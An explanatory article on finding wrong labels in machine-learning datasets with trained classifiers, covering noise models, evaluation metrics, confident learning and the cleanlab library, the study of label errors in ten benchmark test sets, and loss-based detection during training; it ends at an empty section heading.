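# How trained classifiers are used to find wrong labels in training and test data

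## What counts as a label error and how a classifier can reveal one

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort items into categories. Each example carries a label, such as "cat" for a photograph or "positive" for a film review. Developers train a classifier on one set of labelled items and test it on another. Either set can contain wrong labels, because annotators slip or misread their instructions and automatic labelling systems also make mistakes. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, report that around 2% of labels are wrong in several popular language datasets, and above 5% in some.

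Even if only a few per cent of the labels in a test set are wrong, they can account for a large part of a good classifier's apparent mistakes, because it makes few real ones. Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CleanCoNLL*, examined 100 apparent mistakes by a model trained on a well-known news corpus and found that in 47 of them the model was right and the label was wrong.

Rereading every item would take about as much work as labelling the dataset again. Label-error detection reduces this work by running a trained classifier on the data, so that people reread only the items whose labels look improbable given its output. A detector here means any method that flags labels as probably wrong or ranks them by how suspicious they are.

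### Wrong labels, inconsistent labels and ambiguous items

The news corpus is CoNLL-2003, a collection of English newswire from the 1990s in which annotators marked each name as a person, an organisation, a location or "miscellaneous". Several teams have since corrected it, so its faults are unusually well documented.

A label error is a mismatch between an item's given label, which is the one it has in the dataset, and its true label, which is the one it should have under the task's definition. For example, annotators labeled *Durban*, the South African city, as a person in one sentence, although the only label that fits is location. Items to which no available label applies also count as label errors, such as a photograph of a fox in a dataset whose only labels are cat and dog. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), a comparison of ways to repair models trained on wrong labels, uses the standard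 name for this case, open-set noise.

Errors are harder to identify in the labels for sports teams. Klie and colleagues call it inconsistent that *Fiorentina*, the Italian football club, is labelled an organisation while *Japan*, meaning the Japanese national football team, is labelled a location. But Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024) explain in *CoNLL#* that under the corpus's guidelines, a local club that goes by a place name is an organisation and a national team that goes by its country's name is a location, so the label on *Japan* is correct. Rücker and Akbik accept that it is not really an error, but they changed the rule in their own version of the corpus and made national teams organisations. Rueda and colleagues kept the old rule in theirs. Whether the label is wrong therefore depends on which guidelines apply, and a classifier cannot determine that.

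Clubs also appear under both labels. In fixture lists of the form "Anaheim at Buffalo", the annotators marked the visiting team as an organisation and the home team as a location, understandably, since Buffalo is both the opponent and the place of the game. An earlier corrected version of the corpus switched home teams to organisation. Rueda and colleagues describe the switch as complete, but Rücker and Akbik found it in "Calgary at Boston" and not in "LA Clippers at New York". In inconsistent labelling like this, similar items have different labels because the rule was unclear or people applied it unevenly.

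An item is ambiguous if two or more labels are defensible. Klie and colleagues give the sentence "They were visiting relatives", where *visiting* can be a verb or an adjective, and neither choice is an error. Ambiguity becomes a problem when annotators resolve the same case in different ways. In one article, for example, they labeled *Wimbledon* in the phrase "Wimbledon champion" as a location in the body and as miscellaneous in the headline.

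*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, distinguishes annotation errors from legitimate disagreement by their causes. Carelessness, misunderstood instructions and faulty software produce errors, which better training and clearer guidelines can reduce. Real ambiguity and differences of judgement produce variation that nobody can or should remove. The paper cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

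A detector looks for improbable labels without access to the annotator's reasons, so it can flag an ambiguous item just as it can flag *Durban*. Klie and colleagues count that as a benefit because ambiguous items deserve a second look too, but it means that a person still has to decide whether a flagged label is wrong.

### What the classifier computes

For each item, a classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the scores for *Durban* are 4.0 for location, 1.0 for person, 0.5 for organisation and 0 for miscellaneous. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7, 1.6 and 1.0, so the probabilities are about 91%, 4.5%, 2.7% and 1.7%.

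From these numbers a detector can measure how badly the given label, person, fits the item:

- Self-confidence is the probability of the given label, here 0.045.
- Cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 3.1. Had the given label been location, the loss would have been 0.09.
- The logit margin is the raw score of the given label minus the highest raw score of any other label, here 1.0 − 4.0 = −3.0. With location as the given label it would have been +3.0.

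Self-confidence and loss always rank items in the same order of suspicion, because one is a decreasing function of the other (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025, *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*). The margin can rank them differently. Suppose one item's given label has probability 0.30 and a single rival has 0.68, while another item's four labels have 0.25 each. By self-confidence, the second item is more suspicious. The margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the given label's probability to its strongest rival's, so it is about −0.8 for the first item and 0 for the second, which makes the first more suspicious.

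A model trained on data with errors in it can find those errors because training minimises the average loss over the given labels. That average is lowest when the predicted probability of each label matches its frequency among similar items. Suppose 100 similar sentences mention a city, and 97 are labelled location and three are labelled person. The best probabilities for all 100 are then 0.97 for location and 0.03 for person. The three wrong labels stand out because their self-confidence is only 0.03, even though the training data doesn't mark which labels are wrong.

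Most detectors assume that a model trained on mostly correct labels will give low probability to the incorrect ones. This requires correct labels to be the majority among items the model treats as similar, not only in the dataset as a whole. For example, if nearly all home teams in fixture lists are wrongly labelled as locations, the model learns to label them that way and the detector misses the errors. The model must also generalise, because a flexible model trained for long enough can memorise individual wrong labels.

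One guard against memorisation is out-of-sample prediction, in which a model predicts labels only for items it never trained on. The usual procedure is cross-validation, in which the user splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine, predicts the labels of the tenth, and repeats this until every part has predictions. An in-sample prediction comes from a model that did train on the item, and it takes one training run instead of ten. Studies disagree on whether the extra runs help. Klie and colleagues found that most of their classifier-based detectors missed many more errors without cross-validation, whereas Pickler and colleagues found in-sample predictions as good or better for most methods, particularly those that average over the whole course of training.

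Detectors also differ in their output. Some flag labels, giving a yes or no for each one. The simplest of these flags every item whose given label differs from the classifier's most probable label. Others rank labels by a score, such as the loss, and leave the user to decide how far down the list to read. Ranking suits users with a fixed amount of time for checking. Flagging methods set the cutoff themselves but don't put the flagged items in order for checking.

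### How errors arise

The noise rate is the share of given labels that are wrong. Two datasets with the same noise rate can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on which items have the wrong labels and what those labels are.

A common simplification is class-conditional noise, in which the chance of an error depends only on the item's true class. A transition matrix then fully describes the noise. In the invented example below, each row is a true class and each column is a given label.

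| True class | Given: person | Given: organisation | Given: location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Organisation | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Location | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The diagonal holds each class's chance of a correct label, and each row sums to one. With 1,000 names in each class, the matrix implies 30 wrong labels among the persons, 110 among the organisations and 50 among the locations, a noise rate of 6.3%. More than half of the errors are organisations, nearly all of them mislabelled as locations.

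Uniform flips, also called symmetric noise, are the simplest case. Every label has the same chance of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the others. With four classes and a noise rate of 40%, each diagonal entry of the transition matrix is 0.60 and every other entry is about 0.13. Pair flips send all the errors in a class to one fixed partner class. *EDN* (2025), a paper on noise in graph data, explains this pattern by saying that people are more likely to confuse two similar classes. At the same 40% noise rate, each row has 0.60 for the true label and 0.40 for its partner.

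The contrast matters for the shared premise because, with four classes, the true label stays the most frequent one under uniform flips until the noise rate reaches 75%, but under pair flips only until it reaches 50%. Pair flips are also harder in image data because the wrong labels are visually plausible, according to *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026), which proposes a way to correct labels during training.

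Methods that estimate the matrix from the data need a condition like this. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) assumes that items of a class are more likely to receive that class's label than items of any other class are, which means that each diagonal entry in the layout above must be the largest in its column.

Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error varies with the item itself. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produced such noise by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label them. When the contrast drops, a dog loses the details of its fur and snout and looks like a black cat. A handwritten 4 looks like a 9 when its open top fills in. Clear pictures of dogs and 4s keep their labels, so one row of a matrix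 cannot describe the whole class. On some of the resulting datasets, two well-known methods for training on noisy labels failed in ways that did not show up when a similar amount of noise came from unreliable raters.

Human labelling errors seem to depend on the item being labelled. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of human labelling, found that error rates varied more between documents than between annotators, and that annotators were roughly nine times more likely to mislabel ambiguous items. The ninefold figure needs some caution because the study inferred ambiguity from the same annotation patterns that show where the errors are. Class-conditional noise is still the standard assumption, and its defenders say that methods built on it have worked even where the noise varies from item to item.

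The choice also affects how far to trust a test of a detector. Researchers often take a clean dataset and flip some labels at random so that they know exactly where the errors are. Klie and colleagues did this for three of their nine datasets, at a rate of 5%, and found those errors comparatively easy to detect, so a good result on random flips is only weak evidence that a detector will find the mistakes people make.

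### How to score a detector

Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags. Low precision means people waste time checking correct labels, and low recall leaves errors in the data.

For a ranking, both depend on where the checker stops. Suppose a dataset of ten items has three wrong labels, and a detector ranks the mislabeled items first, third and sixth. Average precision is the mean of the precision at those positions (1/1, 2/3 and 3/6), which is 0.72. It is 1 only when every wrong label comes before every correct one. The missed share, which Pickler and colleagues introduced as the false negative rate at a fixed budget, is the share of errors left unfound after the checker reads exactly as many items as there are errors. Here the checker reads three items and finds two errors, so the missed share is one third. It is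 0 for a perfect ranking and, on average, one minus the noise rate for a random one.

Because wrong labels are usually rare, a detector can score well on one measure and poorly on another. If 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong, a detector that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct labels will flag 180 wrong labels and 980 correct ones. Only 15.5% of these 1,160 flagged labels are errors, so a checker reads more than six items for each error found. That is still a large saving, since someone reading at random would have to check about 9,000 items to find 180 errors.

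A popular summary of such performance is ROC AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of correct labels that the detector flags. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. For this detector it is 0.90, and it stays at 0.90 however rare the errors become:

| Wrong labels in 10,000 | Items flagged | Precision | ROC AUC | Average precision |
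|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 1,160 | 15.5% | 0.90 | 0.14 |

The cause is the denominator of the false positive rate. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to such measures, explains that this rate divides false alarms by the number of all negatives, here the correct labels. With 9,800 correct labels, 980 false alarms give a rate of only 10%, though they outnumber the wrong labels found by more than five to one. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, contains a similar example with a ROC AUC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. Klie and colleagues advise against using ROC AUC for label errors at all. They cite, among others, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015), in which Saito and Rehmsmeier showed how easily readers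 misjudge ROC plots when one class is rare.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the rule that average precision is better than ROC AUC whenever positives are rare. They prove that ROC AUC weighs all false alarms equally, while average precision gives more weight to those near the top of the ranking. They argue that the choice of metric should depend on the use, not the imbalance. For label checking, this argument favours average precision, because people start at the top of the list and stop when time runs out. But they also object that average precision can reward improvements in groups where positives are common over improvements elsewhere. In label checking, a detector could therefore score well by finding errors in one badly labelled class while neglecting the rest.

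Calculating recall, average precision or the missed share requires knowing where every error is, which nobody knows for a real dataset. Klie and colleagues suggest that experts carefully relabel a sample and estimate recall from it. If 10,000 labels include 200 errors, a random sample of 500 would contain about ten, too few to tell a detector that finds 90% of the errors from one that finds 70%.

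## Confident learning and the search for errors in ten benchmark test sets

Confident learning estimates how many labels are wrong, which a ranking by loss or self-confidence cannot do. It makes this estimate for each pair of classes, such as dogs labelled cat, and then picks out the items most likely to be mislabelled. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, built the method from older ideas about counting, thresholds and ranking. Pickler and colleagues call it a staple of the literature on noisy labels.

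### A threshold for each class

Confident learning requires the given labels and, for every item, out-of-sample probabilities for all the classes. Any classifier that produces such probabilities can be used, and no labels need to be known to be correct. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang mostly used four-fold cross-validation to get the probabilities. For WebVision, a collection of over a million web images labelled by search query, they used a network that had never been trained on those labels, and finding the errors took three minutes on a laptop.

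A detector that flags plain disagreement between the given label and the most probable one treats a probability of 0.65 for one class as equivalent to 0.65 for any other. But a classifier may be overconfident about cats and hesitant about dogs, and then 0.65 is weak evidence for a cat and strong evidence for a dog. Confident learning therefore compares each probability with a threshold for its own class, which is the mean self-confidence of the items that carry that label:

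*t*(dog) = the sum of the dog probabilities of all items labelled dog ÷ the number of items labelled dog

Suppose 100 images are labeled cat and 100 are labeled dog, rightly or wrongly. The images labeled cat have a mean predicted cat probability of 0.80, and those labeled dog have a mean dog probability of 0.60. These means are the thresholds for the two classes. An image counts towards a class if its predicted probability for that class reaches the threshold.

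An example labeled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.65 and a cat probability of 0.35 passes the dog threshold of 0.60 but not the cat threshold of 0.80, so the method counts it as a dog. An example labeled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.65 and a dog probability of 0.35 passes neither threshold, so the method doesn't count it, although simply checking whether the predicted class differs from the label would flag both examples.

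When an item reaches two thresholds at once, which can happen if the thresholds are low, the method assigns it to the class with the highest probability. The results go into a count matrix, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang call the confident joint. For the 200 images it might look like this:

| Given label | Counted as cat | Counted as dog | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 60 | 15 | 25 |
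| Dog | 4 | 76 | 20 |

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang see an advantage in leaving some items uncounted. An image from a class that isn't in the dataset may get middling probabilities for every label, so it is left out and doesn't distort the counts. However, any label on such an image is wrong, and leaving the image out means that this error is missed.

### From counts to flagged labels

The counts cover only 155 of the 200 images, so the method divides each row by its total and multiplies by the number of images with that given label. Of the 100 images labelled cat, it estimates that 80 are cats (60/75 × 100) and 20 are dogs (15/75 × 100). Of the 100 labelled dog, it estimates that 5 are cats (4/80 × 100) and 95 are dogs (76/80 × 100). The estimated total is 25 errors, a noise rate of 12.5%.

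Dividing everything by 200 gives the joint distribution of given and true labels, the estimated share of the dataset in each combination:

| Given label | True cat | True dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.025 | 0.475 |

Each class's noise rate can be calculated from its column. Dogs make up 0.575 of the dataset and dogs labelled cat make up 0.10, so about 17% of dogs have the wrong label. Cats make up 0.425 and cats labelled dog 0.025, so the rate for cats is about 6%.

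Rescaling assumes that the uncounted items in a row contain the same proportion of errors as the counted ones. This is a strong assumption because the uncounted items are those classified with the least confidence.

What remains is to choose which labels to flag. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang call this pruning because they meant to remove the flagged items before training a new model. Their default is to flag the items that the count matrix puts in a class other than their given label, here 15 + 4 = 19 images. Two other rules start from the rescaled estimates:

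- Prune by class adds up the estimated errors for each given label and flags that many items with the lowest self-confidence. Here it flags 20 "cats" and 5 "dogs".
- Prune by noise rate treats each pair of classes separately. For dogs labelled cat, it flags the 20 "cats" whose dog probability exceeds their cat probability by the most.

With only two classes, prune by class and prune by noise rate flag the same images, because a low cat probability is a high dog probability. With three classes, they can differ. Suppose one image labelled cat has probabilities of 0.10 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.45 for fox, and another has 0.15 for cat and 0.85 for dog. Prune by class ranks the first as more suspicious because its self-confidence, the probability of its given label, is lower. In a search for dogs labelled cat, prune by noise rate ranks the second higher because its dog probability exceeds its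 cat probability by 0.70, compared with 0.35 for the first. A stricter variant flags only items that both rules select.

Both rules can also flag items that the count left out. The example has four counted errors among the "dogs" but an estimate of five, so the fifth flag goes to the uncounted "dog" with the highest cat probability, which could be the one at 0.65.

To test the thresholds, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang changed 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one version of the test, plain disagreement found 98% of the wrong labels with a precision of 56%. The count matrix found 86% with a precision of 67%, and prune by noise rate found 93% with a precision of 65%. The thresholds therefore made the flags more reliable but left more errors undetected. The test suited the method because the artificial errors were class-conditional by design.

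Cleanlab, an open-source Python library, implements the steps above with small safeguards, such as assuming that every class has at least one correct label. It also has a function that estimates how many labels are wrong, using only the cells where the given and true labels agree. In the example, this function estimates that 1 − (0.40 + 0.475) = 12.5% of the labels, or 25, are wrong, while the default rule in the 2019 paper flags only 19. The documentation recommends the function when the user needs only the number of wrong labels, because the cells it uses contain more data and are easier to estimate.

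Northcutt, Mueller and Athalye (2022), in *cleanlab 2.0*, presented the cleanlab library as a general tool for finding errors and training on imperfect data. The company behind it now works on controlling AI agents, but the library still gets updates. The *cleanlab vulnerabilities* page in Snyk's software security database lists version 2.9.0, dated 13 January 2026.

### When the method finds every error

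Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that under certain conditions the count matrix identifies every wrong label and no correct ones. The proof assumes class-conditional noise, meaning every dog has the same chance of being labelled cat. A perfect classifier of the given labels would then give every dog the same probabilities, equal to the noise rates for dogs.

Suppose the estimates in the example are exactly right. Every true dog then gets a dog probability of 0.83, and every true cat gets 0.06. The 100 images labelled dog consist of 95 dogs and 5 cats, so their mean dog probability, which is the threshold, is 0.79. All the dogs are above it, including the 20 labelled cat, and all the cats are far below it. The cat threshold is also 0.79, with true cats at 0.94 and true dogs at 0.17. Every image is therefore counted in the right cell.

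This works because some items labeled "dog" are not dogs, and they pull the threshold below the score that real dogs get. It requires that a larger share of dogs than of any other class be labeled "dog", and the same must hold for every other label. With more than two classes, an item may still reach two thresholds. The tie rule then picks the true class as long as items of each class receive their correct label more often than any other single label.

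No real classifier is this good, so the proof also allows for errors in the probabilities. Some errors affect a whole class equally, as when a network inflates all its cat probabilities by the same factor. The cat threshold then rises by that factor too, so the counts stay the same, provided that no item reaches two thresholds. Simply checking whether the predicted class disagrees with the label doesn't correct for this inflation, which can be large enough that every item is predicted to be a cat.

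The other kind of error varies from item to item. The theorem still holds if these errors leave each probability on the correct side of the threshold. In the example, a cat's probability of 0.94 can fall by 0.15 before it drops below 0.79, but a dog's 0.83 can fall by only about 0.04. The formal statement also requires that the errors spread symmetrically around their class average, that no item reaches two thresholds, and that the dataset is large enough for random errors to average out.

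This makes the theorem weaker than it may sound. It shows that the thresholds are in the right place if the classifier is good enough, but it assumes that the classifier puts every item on the right side of them. A user with real data therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether every wrong label has been flagged.

The margin for error also depends on how the wrong labels are spread across the classes. If 40% of the labels in ten equally common classes are wrong and the flips are uniform, the ideal probability of the true class is 0.60 and the threshold is about 0.38, a margin of 0.22. If the classes instead form pairs that swap labels, the ideal probability stays at 0.60, but the threshold rises to 0.52 and the margin shrinks to 0.08.

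Experiments show the same weakness. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, ran cleanlab on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When they replaced 60% of the labels with classes chosen uniformly at random, 90% of the labels cleanlab flagged were wrong. When they instead moved 40% of the labels to a similar class, only 56% of the flagged labels were wrong, and cleanlab estimated a noise rate of 47.4%, while the true rate was 39.9%. In five tests on CIFAR-10, three with labels from human annotators and two with uniformly random replacements, its estimate was between 70% and 101% of the true noise rate.

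The assumption of class-conditional noise excludes much of what happens in real datasets. For example, it does not allow annotators to mistake a dog for a cat more often when the image has low contrast. It also excludes errors that recur in a recognisable group of items, such as the home teams in the fixture lists of CoNLL-2003. The theory further assumes that each item has exactly one true label from the set, which excludes items with two defensible labels or none.

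Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang defend the assumption by pointing out that an image of a leopard is more likely to be mislabelled as a jaguar than as a bathtub. This is a good argument against uniform flips, but it doesn't show that all leopard images are equally likely to be mislabelled, as the assumption requires.

The researchers' results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, include many cases the theory doesn't cover. The largest group of apparent errors in the training set was 645 images labelled *projectile* that the method counted as *missile*. The method also counted 539 images labelled *tub* as *bathtub*, and 417 from one class named *maillot*, a swimsuit, as belonging to a second class with the same name. The fault in such cases is in the list of classes, so relabelling individual images would not fix it. The researchers inspected 500 randomly chosen flagged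 images and found that 58% had a problem, such as overlapping classes, several objects in one image, or a plain error.

### The ten test sets

By 2021 researchers knew that large training sets contained wrong labels, but they usually treated test labels as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, published that year, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning to look for errors in ten of the most-cited public datasets: six of images, three of text and one of sound. Three of the ten had no separate test set, so the researchers searched the whole dataset.

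For most of the other test sets, they trained a classifier on the training set and then fine-tuned it on the test set with cross-validation, so every prediction was out-of-sample. For ImageNet, they used an existing network, ResNet-50. They estimated the number of errors from the joint distribution and flagged that many items, starting with those whose given label had the lowest probability relative to the most probable alternative label.

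Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then checked the flagged items. Five workers saw each item, along with clear examples of the given class and the class the classifier predicted. They could choose the given label, the classifier's label, both or neither, with the two labels shown in random order. If fewer than three of the five chose the given label, it counted as an error. The workers checked every flagged item in eight datasets and a random sample in the two largest, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews. The checks cost $1,623.29 in total.

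| Dataset | Content | Items searched | Flagged | Confirmed, of those checked | Confirmed errors with an agreed new label | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 67% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 10,000 | 275 | 20% | 33% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 10,000 | 2,235 | 26% | 54% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 29,780 | 2,360 | 19% | 48% | 1.54% |
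| ImageNet | Photographs | 50,000 | 5,440 | 54% | 49% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 75% | 56% | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 93 | 88% | 27% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 55% | 24% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 73% | 41% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 90% | – | 1.35% |

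On average across the datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the estimated error rate was 3.3%. Both figures varied widely between datasets. In MNIST, only 15 of 100 flagged digits were errors, while in AudioSet nearly all the flags were right. The method still greatly reduced the number of examples the workers had to check, which in ImageNet was 11% of the images.

The rule for confirming errors, however, also counted items on which the workers could not agree. Of the 725 confirmed errors in the IMDB film reviews, 552 had no majority for any answer, and most workers preferred the opposite label for only 173. A review that divides five workers may well be ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

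The ImageNet total of 2,916 is similarly mixed. A majority agreed on a new label for 1,428 images and rejected both labels for 293. Another 597 showed both objects, which makes them ambiguous, and 598 had no majority. Only the first two groups are clear label errors, and they make up about 3.4% of the test images, compared with the published 5.8%.

Some flags were false alarms because the image was unusual. One image, correctly labelled *airplane*, showed a runway from inside an aeroplane's cockpit. The workers also made mistakes. One ImageNet photograph labelled *tick* showed a camel spider, which is neither a tick nor a true scorpion, but the workers accepted the classifier's suggestion of *scorpion*.

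### The effect on model rankings

Test sets are used largely to compare models, so Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller also checked whether the wrong labels had led people to prefer worse models. When they recalculated the accuracy of 34 publicly available ImageNet models without the label errors, the ranking hardly changed.

The ranking of the 34 networks did change on the subset of 1,428 images with an agreed new label. NASNet-large fell from first on these images' original labels to 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first, matching only 6.5% of the original labels but 82.4% of the corrected ones.

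The researchers suggested that larger models are better at learning the annotators' systematic mistakes, or that developers had gradually tuned newer designs to the faulty test labels. Either would raise a model's score without making the model more useful. They did not determine which explanation was right.

They then simulated noisier test sets by randomly removing correctly labelled images, which raised the share of the 1,428 mislabelled images from its initial 2.9%. When the share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 in accuracy on the corrected labels, although ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones. The researchers concluded that where labels are poor, people who rely on accuracy against the original labels may choose the wrong model, and that smaller models may be the better choice.

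The way the images were selected weakens this conclusion. An image was included only if a ResNet-50 predicted a label different from the given one and the workers accepted the predicted label. Every corrected label is therefore a prediction of this network, which favours models that make similar predictions.

The full ranking in the appendix to *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* gives further reason for doubt. It includes two versions of ResNet-50 that have the same design and size but come from different software libraries. The PyTorch version came second on the corrected labels, and the Keras version came 28th. All of the top twelve models came from PyTorch. Size cannot explain this pattern, or why SqueezeNet, a very small network, finished near the bottom. The reversal also disappeared when the researchers counted a model as correct if the right label was among its five best guesses.

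A second test, on CIFAR-10, showed a similar reversal among 13 models, but it was measured on only 18 images, so each image changes a model's accuracy on that group by almost six percentage points. The finding that wrong labels can in principle reverse a ranking is sound, but the evidence that they favour large models is much weaker.

### Why the error rates are lower bounds

Checking the flagged items removes false alarms but doesn't show how many errors the method missed, so the number of confirmed errors is only a minimum for the test set. If a method flags 100 of 1,000 items and people confirm 50 errors, the test set contains at least 50, but there could be 10 or 200 more among the 900 items that nobody read.

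To find out how many label errors confident learning had missed, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller reviewed a sample of ImageNet themselves, with the help of an experienced labeller. They took one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes and one flagged image from each of the 934 classes that had any. The reviewers did not know which images had been flagged. At least two of them judged each image, looking up unfamiliar classes, and they discussed the 438 images on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus. They spent an average of 67 seconds per image, compared with about five for the crowd workers.

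| Reviewers' verdict | Flagged images (934) | Unflagged images (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Given label correct | 548 | 840 |
| Classifier's label correct | 165 | 32 |
| Both labels fit | 122 | 91 |
| Neither label fits | 99 | 37 |

The researchers found problems in 41% of flagged images and 16% of unflagged ones. But unflagged images made up 89% of the test set, so the problem images among them came to about 14% of all the images. The researchers added the roughly 6% that crowd workers had confirmed and estimated a total of close to 20%, more than three times the figure in their main table.

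More than half of the problems in the unflagged sample were images that both labels fit. Excluding these ambiguous images, 28% of the flagged images and 7% of the unflagged ones had a wrong label. Weighted by group size, these rates average about 9% across the test set, and only a third of the wrong labels were flagged.

A lower bound of this kind can also be too high if the people checking the labels reject correct ones. The crowd rule counted 453 of the 934 flagged images as errors, while the expert reviewers found 386. For ImageNet, this difference matters much less than the errors among the unflagged images.

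The study includes no comparable review of the other nine datasets, so their error rates are minimums, and how far they fall below the true rates is unknown. That gap probably varies with the data and the classifier. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that confident learning with its default settings found less than a quarter of the wrong labels in a document benchmark that people have since reviewed in full.

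## Ranking labels by loss and by behaviour during training

Confident learning uses a model's predictions after training has ended, while other methods use its predictions during training. A network usually needs more epochs, or passes through the training data, to fit a wrong label than a correct one. A detector can therefore record how well the network fits each given label during training and rank the labels by that record. The detector uses in-sample predictions, so it doesn't need cross-validation.

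### Why wrong labels take longer to learn

A large enough network can fit any set of labels, even random ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks learn real data the same way they learn random data. They trained a small network for one epoch from 100 different starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When random noise replaced the images, error rates varied between examples about as much as chance would predict. The researchers concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and memorise individual examples later.

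In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), Liu, Razavian and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random and trained a network on the result. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but by the end it had memorised their wrong labels.

This happens because each training item pushes the network's prediction towards the item's given label, with a force proportional to the gap between the two. Suppose 100 similar photographs show dogs, and 90 are labelled dog and 10 cat. At the start, the network gives each photograph a dog probability of 0.5. The 90 correct labels push this probability up with a total force of 90 × 0.5 = 45, and the 10 wrong ones push it down with a force of 10 × 0.5 = 5. When the probability reaches 0.9, the forces are 90 × 0.1 = 9 and 10 × 0.9 = 9, so they cancel. From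 then on, the network can reduce its loss only by memorising details peculiar to the ten mislabelled photographs, such as an odd background.

Liu and colleagues proved that even a linear classifier goes through these two stages. The proof holds for two clusters of points at any noise rate below 50%, as long as the clusters are tight enough and the data has somewhat fewer dimensions than items.

The time between the two stages depends on the training procedure. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), simple networks trained on small image datasets fitted all the labels after a median of 18 epochs when the labels were clean, and after 113 to 122 when some were wrong. With a different optimiser, the networks never fitted all the noisy labels.

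The order can reverse. Networks normally update after each small batch of items, but in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) updated theirs once per epoch, using all the items together. The task was arithmetic with remainders, with some answers wrong. The networks began to fit the wrong answers slightly before the correct ones, and the gap was larger when wrong answers were rarer. The same happened with MNIST's handwritten digits. Liu and Lu suggest that each wrong label pushes the network harder, as in the dog example. Most detectors use small batches, so this result doesn't show that they fail, but it does show that the usual order doesn't hold under every training procedure.

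### Loss at one point in training

The simplest score is the loss on the given label after a chosen epoch. Many methods for training on noisy data keep items with a small loss and discard or down-weight the others. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls this principle a cornerstone of the field.

Losses are of little use for finding wrong labels in the first epochs, when the network has learned too little, and after memorisation, when the losses on wrong labels are small too. Small-loss selection also favours easy items. Liu and colleagues point out that the network already predicts these well, so it learns little from them, and that they may be too uniform to prepare it for new data.

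A ranking by loss also needs a cutoff. In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) set one by fitting a mixture of two bell curves to the losses of all the items. They took the curve with the smaller mean to represent items with correct labels and the other to represent items with wrong ones. The mixture gives the probability that each item's label is correct.

Suppose the fit assigns 80% of the items to a curve with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.3, and 20% to a curve with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.8. An item with a loss of 1.0 has an 80% probability of being correctly labelled. At a loss of 1.2, the probability is 31%. DivideMix usually sets the cutoff at 50%. The weight of the second curve, 20%, is also an estimate of the noise rate.

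DivideMix uses the division to train the network. Items below the cutoff lose their labels but stay in the training data as unlabelled examples. A network trained on its own division could reinforce its mistakes, because a wrong label that passed once would get an even smaller loss in the next epoch. Li, Socher and Hoi therefore trained two networks, each of which divided the data for the other.

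The mixture model works only if the losses form two distinct groups. When the researchers changed 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels to similar classes, such as deer to horse, the network overfitted within ten epochs of ordinary training. Most losses were then close to zero, and the two groups merged. The researchers spread the losses out again by penalising confident predictions during these first epochs. Networks learn errors that follow a pattern more easily than random ones, so there is less time to detect them before the network fits them.

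### Averages over many epochs

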